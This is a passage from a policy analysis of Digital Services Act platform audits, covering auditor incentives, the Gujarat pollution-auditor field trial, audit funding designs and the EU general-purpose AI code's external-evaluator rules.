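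X raised a related objection in its defence, arguing that platforms would put less detail in their risk assessments if the Commission used statements from them as evidence of breaches. The Commission did not accept that this undermined its case, but the incentive is real and applies to audits too. The Commission used details from FTI's report against X, which gives platforms a reason to prefer auditors who report less. Audits would be pointless if regulators ignored their findings, so the remedy has to be limiting the platform's control over the auditor and the scope of the audit.

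### Rules that would have changed the outcome

The law could require a platform to get the regulator's approval before dismissing its auditor. EU law on company accounts is milder. Article 38 of the Audit Directive allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a disagreement over accounting treatment or audit procedures. The company and the auditor must also explain a dismissal or resignation to the authority that oversees auditors.

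A similar rule in the DSA might not have helped FTI. It would protect an auditor during its appointment, but platforms need a new audit every year and can let a one-year contract end. To cover that situation, the law would have to require approval for non-renewal as well, or make platforms appoint auditors for several years.

But requiring approval could also keep a poor auditor in place. FTI's work on researchers' access would have been a fair reason to look for another firm, and the regulator would have had to decide whether X was objecting to the auditor's mistakes or to its criticism. A lighter rule would let the platform change auditors but require both the platform and the auditor to give the regulator their reasons. That would not have kept FTI in place, but the Commission would have known more about why FTI left.

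Banning auditors from withholding conclusions merely because the Commission is investigating would have had a more direct effect. BDO would have had to audit all ten duties, and X would have gained little by replacing FTI with a more cautious firm. The ban would also have applied to the audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which never changed auditors. Holznagel believes the DSA already forbids withholding conclusions for this reason, so the Commission could start by stating this clearly in its audit rules.

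The rules could also require a new auditor to follow up on its predecessor's recommendations. Even without the Commission's evidence, BDO could have checked whether X had since completed the missing assessment of data-related risks and assessed each of its recommender systems.

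## Whether vague duties or weak methods explain the platform audits

There are two main explanations for why platform auditors checked procedures on systemic risk instead of measuring the risks. The first is that the law was too vague. Nobody had defined how to measure a systemic risk or how much of it is acceptable, so auditors had no benchmark and relied on paperwork. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that the Commission's audit rules recommend no standard definitions, methods or datasets. The think tank interface warned that the lack of concrete guidelines could encourage "audit-washing", where platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reports that the large audit firms themselves complained to the Commission before it adopted the rules, arguing that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make audits harder to compare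 and could undermine auditors' independence.

The second explanation is that the audits were weak because auditors used techniques that reveal little about how an algorithm behaves and had little incentive to examine a client more closely. Holznagel leans towards this explanation, because an auditor can't assess compliance with a law without interpreting it. EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". In its Facebook report, EY copied the text of each duty as the audit criterion and added Facebook's own definitions where the company had any.

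Many of the DSA's duties are much more specific than the duty to assess systemic risks, which makes it possible to test the two explanations. If vagueness were the only cause, auditors would examine the specific duties thoroughly and in similar ways, whereas weak methods would make those audits shallow or inconsistent too. If both explanations are partly right, audits of specific duties would be better, but not reliably good.

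### How the auditors gathered evidence

Zornetta found that all of the first audits except those of Wikipedia and X followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. The standard covers how to plan an audit, collect evidence and report the results, but the criteria for compliance have to come from the DSA. The Commission requires reasonable assurance, which makes the work harder because the auditor must state positively that the platform complied. With "limited assurance", a lower level, an auditor states only that it found no evidence of a material error.

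An auditor could apply all five of the standard's techniques to a switch that turns off personalised recommendations. The auditor could inspect the design documents, watch an employee demonstrate the switch, interview the engineers, ask an outside testing company to confirm its results, and, for re-performance, use the switch and check that the recommendations change.

Auditors usually apply these techniques at a single point in time, which suits a ledger better than a recommender system that keeps adapting to its users. The switch might change the recommendations on the first day, but within a week the system might have inferred the user's interests again from viewing times.

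A platform's explanations of its own system can also mislead an auditor who doesn't check them against users' activity. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues cite research on the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. For accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok explained 34% of the videos with "You commented on similar videos".

Traditional audits don't seem inherently limited to a single moment, although Solarova and colleagues consider them so. An auditor could repeat the re-performance every day for a month using many accounts, and the Commission's audit rules already allow such experiments.

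### Three duties on four platforms

Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that involve algorithms. Platforms must give users some control over recommendations, including an option without profiling. They may not show minors advertisements based on profiling or use sensitive data, such as political opinions or health, to target advertisements at anyone. Two of the researchers read all four reports. For each platform and duty, the team recorded how the auditor tested compliance, what evidence it cited and what it concluded.

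| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that users could easily find and change the setting | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no profiled advertisements | Stated that YouTube sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows known minors no advertisements | Gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors |
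| Avoid targeting based on sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Cited contracts that make the data controller responsible | Tested that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

The auditors tested the same duties in different ways. EY checked that YouTube's settings had an effect, but mainly checked that Facebook's and Instagram's settings existed. The same firm applied the same law in the same year, so the wording of the law does not explain the difference, although the companies had supplied their own benchmarks.

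This mattered in Facebook's case. Campaign groups had complained that the platform's option without profiling was not "sticky", meaning that a user's choice did not last. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention the problem. The auditor could have found it by selecting the option, closing the app and opening it again. EY would have had to notice the problem before it could consider the legal question of whether the DSA requires the choice to last.

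The checks on sensitive data all miss indirect targeting. An advertiser that cannot select people with diabetes might reach many of them by selecting people who watch videos about low-sugar cooking. Blocking keywords and removing menu options would not prevent this. An auditor would have to examine who receives the advertisements to find out whether it happens.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube passed based on claims without published figures. Four reports are too few to establish a general pattern.

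The study has other limits. It covers only two audit firms and the first round of audits, and the researchers saw only the public versions of the reports. The confidential versions may describe more thorough tests. The comparison on minors is also incomplete because KPMG withheld its conclusion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors, which is separate from the ban on profiled advertising. The researchers also develop the kind of testing they recommend as a remedy. The study gives strong evidence of how differently auditors explained their conclusions, but weaker evidence of how much testing they did.

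### Audits of the platforms' own figures

Zornetta studied duties that are closer to ordinary accounting. Platforms must publish regular reports on content moderation, with figures on removals, error rates of automated systems, and moderators' language skills. They must also send the Commission a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, which the Commission keeps in a public database of more than nine billion entries. Zornetta read the public versions of all nineteen first-round audits to see how the auditors had checked this information.

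The audits found real errors. Deloitte recalculated Zalando's published figures from the company's data and got different numbers. It also found that Booking.com had misreported the number of official orders it received about unsafe or illegal products, and had left out moderators' accuracy rates for five EU languages. EY found that YouTube had sent 14% of its statements of reasons after its own four-day limit. A software bug at Apple had kept some statements from reaching the database in September and October 2023.

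These findings support the first explanation, because auditors did better when they had something definite to count. The second round of audits also supports it. KPMG found that content moderation duties, such as handling complaints, received the most negative opinions. Platforms may have complied less with these duties, but auditors also seem more willing to fail a platform when they can point to a concrete error.

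However, the audits of figures were also uneven. FTI passed X on the duty to submit statements of reasons. X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions against content that broke its terms of service, but the database of these statements contained none in which X reported using automation. FTI should have asked X to explain the mismatch, although it does not prove that X withheld statements, since platforms' internal categories often differ from the database's. Both sources were public, and FTI could have compared them without interpreting a vague term. Zornetta found that few auditors made such comparisons systematically.

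LinkedIn's audit had a different problem. The company had no documented list of the steps and systems it used to produce its transparency reports, so Deloitte could not design suitable tests and gave no conclusion. A more skilled auditor would have had the same difficulty, and clearer law might have helped only by requiring LinkedIn to keep better records.

Zornetta's results are hard to compare with the official opinions because the article uses categories, such as "partly compliant", that are not in the Commission's rules. The article's overview lists no outright failures for Google Maps, although the service received a negative overall opinion. The mismatch at X comes from earlier research by Zornetta and others, so it shows that auditors missed one error but not how often they missed errors.

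The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares audits of eight platforms on the duty to give influencers a way to declare that their posts are advertising. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors understood the duty differently and were not equally rigorous. This duty is one of the more concrete ones in the DSA, so vagueness alone cannot easily explain the result.

### Vague terms in precise duties

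A defender of the auditors could reply that these duties are less precise than they look. The DSA does not define how long "undue delay" is, so EY used YouTube's limit of four days. It also does not specify how a platform becomes "aware with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Platforms must also disclose the "main parameters" of their recommender systems. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that TikTok defined these as "broad categories of signals" and Snap as the primary factors determining the system's output. YouTube and X did not define them.

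The legal definition of "profiling" comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and covers automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as interests or behaviour. But researchers have not agreed on a measure or threshold for deciding whether a set of recommendations is profiled. Two competent auditors could therefore run different tests and reach different conclusions about the same platform.

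This reply explains only part of the inconsistency. Even if the law defined "reasonable certainty" exactly, readers would still need EY's accuracy figures to judge its conclusion on YouTube. Nor does a missing definition explain why FTI overlooked the mismatch in X's records. Auditors can also make a vague term testable themselves. The DSA requires terms and conditions to use clear and plain language, and Holznagel credits FTI with applying specific readability tests to X's terms and disclosing the benchmark.

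Clarity is also only part of what makes a duty easy to audit. Zornetta's auditors found errors largely by counting and comparing records. The duties in *Beyond the Checkbox* concern how a system treats its users, and the evidence for that is mostly in the system's behaviour. Even when the law describes such duties clearly, an auditor still needs a suitable method for them.

### Testing with simulated users

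Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors add behavioural tests, which they call algorithmic auditing. The auditor creates accounts with chosen ages and interests, and software or paid testers use them for days or weeks. The auditor records what the platform shows each account and looks for the behaviour being tested. The Wall Street Journal investigated TikTok's recommendations in a similar way in 2021. Solarova and colleagues would keep traditional audits, because auditors can't use simulated users to check a company's security or governance.

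In a later study, *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues tried the method on TikTok's advertising to minors. In December 2025, they ran four pairs of automated accounts over German internet connections. Each pair simulated a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest in beauty, fitness, gaming or politics.

On the first day, each account searched for its topic and engaged with matching videos. It then used TikTok's main feed for an hour a day over ten days. A language model decided from each video's description whether it matched the account's topic. The account watched, liked and saved the matching videos and skipped the others.

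A second AI model examined three frames from every video for three types of advertising. Formal advertisements are those that TikTok is paid to promote. Disclosed advertisements are other commercial posts that their creators have labelled, and undisclosed advertisements are those without a label.

The researchers measured profiling as the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, minus the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. For instance, if beauty advertisements made up 60% of those shown to a minor interested in beauty and 20% of those shown to minors with other interests, the profiling effect would be 40 percentage points. The subtraction is necessary because beauty advertising is common on TikTok for everyone.

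The researchers excluded the politics pair because their model classified its videos poorly. TikTok showed the other six accounts 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. The researchers found no evidence of profiling in the formal advertisements shown to minors, which is consistent with TikTok obeying the ban. But the disclosed and undisclosed advertisements shown to minors closely matched their interests. Profiling was five to eight times as strong in these as in formal advertisements shown to adults.

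This does not mean TikTok broke the ban, because the DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote. A post that a brand pays an influencer to make falls outside that definition. An auditor could test the ban perfectly and still have to pass TikTok. The problem here is the law's scope, which is clear enough but leaves out much of the commercial content that minors see.

The evidence is also thin in places. The researchers used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so one unusual account could have shaped the results. The three minors saw 265 advertisements, and 169 of these went to the account interested in beauty. Minors saw few formal advertisements, which made any profiling in them harder to detect. The accounts used TikTok's website on a computer instead of its phone app. When the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, they agreed with the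 model about the type of advertising in roughly 90% of cases.

It is also unclear why the unlabelled advertising matched minors' interests. The accounts liked every video on their topic, so a system that recommends beauty videos to people who like them would also recommend disguised beauty advertisements, without treating them differently from other videos. The results suggest that minors receive commercial content that suits their interests, but not that TikTok selects it because it is commercial.

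Even the choice of measure can change an audit's result. *Beyond the Checkbox*, by Solarova and colleagues, had sketched a similar audit that would conclude that minors were being profiled unless they saw significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, so auditors using this rule could wrongly conclude that a law-abiding platform was profiling minors. The later study used a better test, which compared minors with other minors.

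Behavioural audits also have practical drawbacks. Auditors need separate software for each platform and must adapt it to each question. Simulated users behave more predictably than real people, and researchers often struggle to replicate one another's results. A platform could also treat test accounts differently if it recognised them. An official auditor could reduce some of these problems by using its legal access to the platform's data to compare the test results with what real users saw.

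### Sampling content by risk

Simulated users can show what a system recommends, but they are less useful for judging whether moderators make the right decisions. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors assess those decisions by examining samples of content chosen for each systemic risk.

For election disinformation, an auditor might begin with posts about one country's election in the weeks before the vote. It would group them by language and format, then sample from every group so that small ones were not missed. At least two trained reviewers would judge each sampled post separately, using a written guide to the relevant rules. The auditor would measure how often the reviewers agreed, and a panel of experts would settle disagreements. The auditor would then compare these judgements with the platform's decisions to estimate the platform's mistakes.

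The auditor would ideally sample posts both before and after moderation, to learn what people try to publish and what other users can still see. Outside researchers can rarely obtain the pre-moderation sample, because the platform has already removed some of the posts. An official auditor has a right to that data, which is a good reason to make this sampling part of the yearly audit.

The first auditors used samples, usually small. Sekwenz and colleagues found that EY tested 25 items from groups of more than 250. For smaller groups, it tested 10%, with a minimum of five. If the 25 items contained an exception, EY tested at least 15 more. At Zalando, one of Deloitte's tests covered 16 notices. The Commission's rules require samples to be representative but set no minimum size.

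A sample of 25 may be enough to check an automatic control that treats every case the same way, but moderation decisions vary much more. If a platform mishandled 5% of its cases, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors about 28% of the time. If it mishandled 10%, the sample would still contain no errors about 7% of the time. EY could draw on other evidence, but 25 cases are too few to show whether moderation works equally well in the EU's 24 official languages.

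Some problems would remain even with larger samples. A reply such as "yes, let's do that" looks harmless until the reviewer reads the antisemitic post above it. A single video can combine speech, captions and hashtags in different languages. Reviewers may disagree about what is illegal, and even the platform has no complete record of violations to check the sample against. Sampling also works better for harmful posts than for harmful design, because no individual video shows whether an app is addictive.

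Some duties allow a simpler test. Holznagel points out that under Germany's earlier law on illegal content, the NetzDG, testers sent platforms a substantial number of notices and watched how the platforms responded. DSA auditors could do the same to test how platforms handle reports of illegal content. Holznagel found no sign of such broad testing in the first round of audits.

### What better guidance could fix

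The Commission could correct many of these faults without changing the DSA. It could set time limits for common types of decision, define "main parameters", and require auditors to publish sample sizes and error rates. It could also require them to test user settings over several weeks with multiple accounts. Zornetta recommends requiring auditors to compare transparency reports with the database, and platforms to document how the two correspond. The comparison would probably have exposed the mismatch at X, and the documentation might have helped Deloitte audit LinkedIn.

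Detailed rules could let platforms prepare for the tests, and auditors might do only the required minimum. Solarova and colleagues also warn that rigid standards could fail to keep up with changing algorithms. The Commission could limit these problems by setting the measures and minimum sample sizes while letting auditors choose the accounts, dates and topics. Holznagel suggests that the Commission could also investigate poor auditing as a possible breach of Article 37.

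Guidance would help less with systemic risk. The Commission could tell auditors how to measure minors' exposure to harmful videos, but how much exposure is acceptable would remain a political judgement. Legislators would have to change the DSA's definition of an advertisement to bring paid influencer posts under the ban on profiled advertising.

Guidance would not remove an auditor's incentive to be lenient either. Even with a detailed standard, the auditor decides how hard to press for missing documents and how to interpret an ambiguous result. FTI and BDO audited X under the same rules, but only FTI reached conclusions on systemic risk. Who chooses and pays the auditor matters more when a duty depends more on the auditor's judgement.

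## An experiment on who pays the auditor

Under the DSA, every platform chooses and pays its own auditor, so comparing the audits cannot show how much this arrangement affects them. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides better evidence, though from a different kind of audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of choosing, paying and supervising the auditors who measure industrial pollution.

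### The trial in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat began requiring yearly audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant in the later trial would normally hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports.

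Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose at random which plants would come under new rules.

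| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None until late 2010, then a sample for research only | Another team re-measured a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In 2010, pay varied from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

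Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, did the re-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney gases. The re-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that rate by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

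Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

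However, the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants seem to have cut pollution where an honest report was most likely to bring a severe penalty. More honest platform audits might change behavior less, since a negative opinion under the DSA carries no penalty of its own.

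### Separating the parts of the reform

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool, the higher flat fee and the re-checks together. They had too few plants to test each part separately, so the trial cannot show the effect of changing only the source of the auditors' pay.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still skip the measurements. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to please the plants that might rehire them. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

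The trial provides some evidence about individual parts of the new rules. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no such jump under the old rules. The bonus probably helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old rules became more accurate after someone re-checked one of their plants.

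An Italian reform provides better evidence on the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayors used to choose who audited their municipalities' budgets, but under a 2011 law the government began drawing auditors at random as existing terms ended between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that had already switched with those still waiting. The share of auditors who stayed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because municipalities collected more property tax.

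Italy achieved this without Gujarat's programme of re-checks. The effect was larger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and was still eligible for a second, which suggests that the prospect of reappointment had made auditors more lenient. But the reform also brought in many new auditors and set minimum experience requirements for larger municipalities, so changed incentives account for only part of the improvement. In 2019, large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

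### The auditor's choice

A simple model shows how these reforms could work. Suppose an auditor has found a breach and must decide whether to report it. Let *d* be the extra chance that the client drops the auditor for reporting it, and *F* the value of the future fees the auditor would lose. If the auditor overlooks the breach, *c* is the chance of being caught and *P* is the penalty, including any fine, lost licence and damage to its reputation. The auditor gains by leniency when:

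*d × F > c × P*

Suppose the client is worth €5 million in future fees, and reporting the breach raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points. Reporting then has an expected cost of €2 million. If an auditor who overlooks the breach has a 5% chance of being caught and would lose €10 million, overlooking it has an expected cost of only €500,000. The auditor is therefore €1.5 million better off, on average, overlooking the breach.

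Random assignment lowers *d*, because the client can no longer drop the auditor. If *d* falls from 40% to 2%, honesty costs the auditor only €100,000, and even a 5% chance of being caught is enough to deter leniency. If the client still chooses the auditor, the regulator would have to catch more than 20% of lenient auditors or impose a penalty of more than €40 million to deter it.

Re-checks raise *c*. A flat fee set in advance stops the client from offering more money for a favourable report. Higher pay raises *P*, because an auditor has more to lose from being barred, but it also raises *F* if clients still choose their auditors, because each client is worth more. Gujarat's bonus added a direct reward for accuracy. The gap between the highest and lowest payments was 17,500 rupees, or 39% of the average fee.

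Future fees can come from much more than the DSA audit. The firm that audits a platform's financial accounts can also perform its DSA audit. *Accounting’s Big Lie*, by POGO, an American group that campaigns for government accountability, notes that big companies can pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year. A firm that wants to keep such a client could have a reason to be lenient even if the DSA audit itself earned it little.

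The model also helps explain why platform auditors so often withheld conclusions. A disclaimer lets an auditor avoid a harsh verdict on the client. The Commission did not formally object to disclaimers, so auditors have had little reason to expect a penalty for them. An auditor can lose a client after a critical report, as FTI did when X moved to BDO, although it is not clear that the report caused the change.

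Real auditors also care about professional standards, and few would make such an explicit calculation. But an auditor that depends on a client can favour the client without intending to, such as by accepting a weak explanation or not asking for another test.

### Audit capture under the DSA

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned of this problem in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the EU adopted the DSA. They argued that very large platforms could use their market power against their auditors, which they called "audit capture", and that risks to society might then go undetected.

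Laux and Sutcliffe (2022), in *Powerful Platforms Should Be Regulated*, discuss several ways this could happen. Only a few platforms need such audits, so each client matters a lot to an auditor. Auditors need the platform's data, and an auditor with data science skills might later want a job in the industry. Firms that please the platforms could win repeated contracts until a few firms dominate the market. Laux compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Three agencies held over 90% of the market, inflated their ratings of risky mortgage investments, and took their rivals' ratings into account when setting their own.

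The first DSA audits resembled that market in some respects. Three firms dominated them, and most auditors followed the same industry template. This does not prove capture. Large firms may have won the work because of their size and experience, and a shared template can make audits more consistent.

The DSA's independence rules reduce an auditor's dependence on the platform, but a firm can still expect up to ten years of fees. Gujarat's stricter three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting.

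Laux also mentions measures that would go further. France requires some companies to appoint two audit firms that work together, which could make each more likely to notice the other's leniency. EU rules on financial audits make some auditors wait two years before taking a senior job with a former client. A regulator could also appoint the auditor, which would have the most direct effect on *d*. None of these measures would guarantee access to evidence, and access was also a problem for FTI at X.

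### Five ways to pay for an audit

| Design | Who can drop the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | The client | A strict auditor may lose future work |
| Client pays, regulator assigns | The regulator | The client can still offer other work |
| Pool funded by a levy | The body that runs the pool | Companies may challenge the levy in court |
| Public budget | The government | Politicians can cut the budget or apply pressure |
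| Insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer cares mainly about losses it covers |

A platform knows its own systems, so it may be better than a regulator at choosing an auditor that understands them. In Italy, Vannutelli found that random assignment brought larger improvements when the auditors were more expert. A regulator that assigns auditors should therefore choose only from firms qualified for the particular job. American plans for private verifiers of AI developers leave the choice of verifier to the developer.

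After the trial, plants in Gujarat still paid their auditors but could no longer choose them. 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study, reports that the regulator adopted random assignment and a predetermined fee. Since 2015, software has assigned the auditors, which also prevents officials from favouring a particular firm. This seems like a good compromise, because the model suggests that the source of the money matters less than whether the client can choose the auditor or bargain over the price. But the trial tested payment from a central pool, so its results do not directly show how well the 2015 version works.

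A levy-funded pool goes further, because the client cannot delay payment or argue about the bill. The body running the pool can also spend some of the money on re-checks, which no client would want to pay for.

If taxpayers fund the audits, the auditor doesn't need the company's money. Solarova and colleagues include state-funded audit bodies among the alternatives they think the debate has overlooked. But a state-funded auditor could come to depend on the government, which might want a national AI company to succeed or might use the company's products itself.

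An insurer that has to pay when something goes wrong wants to know the real risk, so an auditor that overlooks a danger could lose the insurer's business. The prospect of future fees, which usually encourages auditors to be lenient, would then encourage them to be strict. But this works only for losses the insurer would have to cover. Damage to an election may not lead to any claim, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the insurer is able to pay. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that has gone years without a claim might tolerate a lenient auditor to keep a large customer.

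Some outside researchers avoid the problem by working without a contract with the platform. AlgorithmWatch's *Diverse auditing ecosystem for algorithmic risks* argues that such auditors face less risk of capture. However, they still need funding and lack the access to internal records that Article 37 gives the official auditor.

### The DSA's supervisory fee

Large platforms in the EU already pay a yearly levy for the Commission's supervision under Article 43 of the DSA. The amount depends on the number of monthly users and is capped at 0.05% of the company's worldwide annual net income. The levy does not cover the Article 37 audits, which platforms buy separately.

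The European Commission levied €54.8 million in fees in 2025 to cover its costs in 2026, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Every company paid on time. In 2025, the Commission spent €42.6 million on the tasks the fee covers. That paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff and for outside contracts on subjects such as recommender systems, financial scams and the protection of minors. Since the fee already pays for outside expertise, the Commission could probably use some of it to recheck a sample of auditors' conclusions without a change in the law. Paying for the audits themselves would require an amendment to Article 37.

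The Commission spent €15.7 million less in 2025 than it had expected. About half of the underspend was in staff costs, because recruitment took longer than planned. A levy can secure money for audits, but the regulator still has to find people who can do or supervise the work.

Meta and TikTok have also challenged the levy. Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* describes their complaint that the fee falls too heavily on profitable firms, while loss-making rivals with many users pay nothing. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024.

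In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel judgment on Meta, the General Court of the European Union annulled the decisions that set the companies' fees for 2023. The Commission had put its method for counting users in those individual decisions. The court held that the method was an essential part of calculating the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, a set of general rules that the European Parliament and the Council can block. The court found no error in the obligation to pay. It kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so the Commission could correct the procedure.

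The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court accepted the Commission's right to use one counting method for all platforms. But the court did not decide whether the Commission could fairly rely on user data from third parties, as Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*. Both judgments were under appeal when the European Commission reported in March 2026. Companies had eleven cases pending over the fees, six of them over fees set in 2025.

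The Commission has so far continued to collect the fee despite these disputes. A legislature that wants a levy for AI audits could avoid some of the litigation by writing the formula into the law. It should also avoid copying the cap on net income, because a loss-making AI developer would pay nothing, however dangerous its models might be.

### Where the trial may not carry over

Gujarat's auditors measured well-defined quantities, such as particulate matter, which was limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A second team could repeat a measurement at the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later. If an auditor's readings repeatedly differed widely from the second team's, the auditor was probably at fault.

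Systemic risk has no comparable measure, as the Centre for Competition Policy's *CCP Response to EC Consultation on DSA Delegated Regulation on Audits* warned. If one auditor accepts a platform's steps against election disinformation and another rejects them, the regulator cannot tell from the disagreement alone which auditor was lenient. Re-checks would then do little to raise *c*. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor could even make audits worse, because each firm would profit from predicting the other's opinion, much as the rating agencies followed their rivals.

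Many other platform duties are easier to re-check. A second team could recalculate the figures in a transparency report, send test notices about illegal content, or check whether a user's choice of recommendations stays in place for a week. For an AI model, it could run the same test on the same version or regrade a sample of the answers. But repeating a trial that measures how much a model helps novices with laboratory work could cost nearly as much as the original, and whether a developer's safety policy is good enough would still be a matter of judgment.

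Italy's reform gives some reason to think that assigning auditors can help even when their work is difficult to re-check. Municipal auditors there advised on budgets throughout the year, which was harder to verify than a pollution reading. But Vannutelli could still see whether the reform had worked by comparing surpluses and debt repayments in municipal accounts. It would be harder to tell whether better audits had reduced a platform's effect on elections or the risk of an AI catastrophe.

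The supply of auditors is another constraint. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas five firms carried out the first nineteen DSA audits. If conflicts of interest ruled out some of those five, a random draw might give a platform the same auditor almost every year. Duflo and colleagues also note that an auditor may need time to learn a complicated client's books, and suggest assigning auditors to such clients for more than a year. A term of several years that the client cannot cut short would give the auditor that time without creating a reason to seek reappointment.

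A similar reform would probably also improve audits less in Europe. Before the reform, Gujarat's auditors appear to have invented many of their readings, and there is no evidence that platform auditors have done anything similar. Platform auditors' main failings were shallow tests and missing conclusions. Assigning auditors would give them one less reason to be cautious, but an assigned auditor could still decline to judge compliance with a duty under investigation if it feared contradicting the Commission.

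## External evaluators under the EU code for general-purpose AI

Under the EU code for general-purpose AI, companies choose their own external evaluators, as platforms choose their auditors under the DSA, but these evaluators only test the model and do not judge legal compliance.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) contains the code's official text and lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which sets out the rules on outside testing in Appendix 3.5.

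### The default and its two exceptions

A company that signs the chapter must have qualified outsiders test its model, in addition to the tests its own staff run. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a company might need outside tests for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. The Code names four risks that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

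These tests are part of the full risk assessment that a company completes before it puts a model on the EU market. The company repeats the assessment if something, such as a major upgrade, undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, but it can reuse any parts that are still valid. It doesn't need external evaluators for the quicker checks during development.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and must have no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have reached the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office.

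The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from measurement error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the company must know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

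This exception has a gap, because outsiders need not have tested the reference model. Each model in a series could improve slightly on the one before and serve as the reference for the next, until the latest was far more capable than any that outsiders had tested. The company would have to conclude at each step that the risk had not materially increased, but the Code does not require it to compare the latest model with the first.

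The other exception applies when a company has searched early for evaluators, promptly notified those it identified, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that relies on this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company decides whether either exception applies and needs no one's approval. It must justify its decision in the Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market.

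### Who qualifies and what they receive

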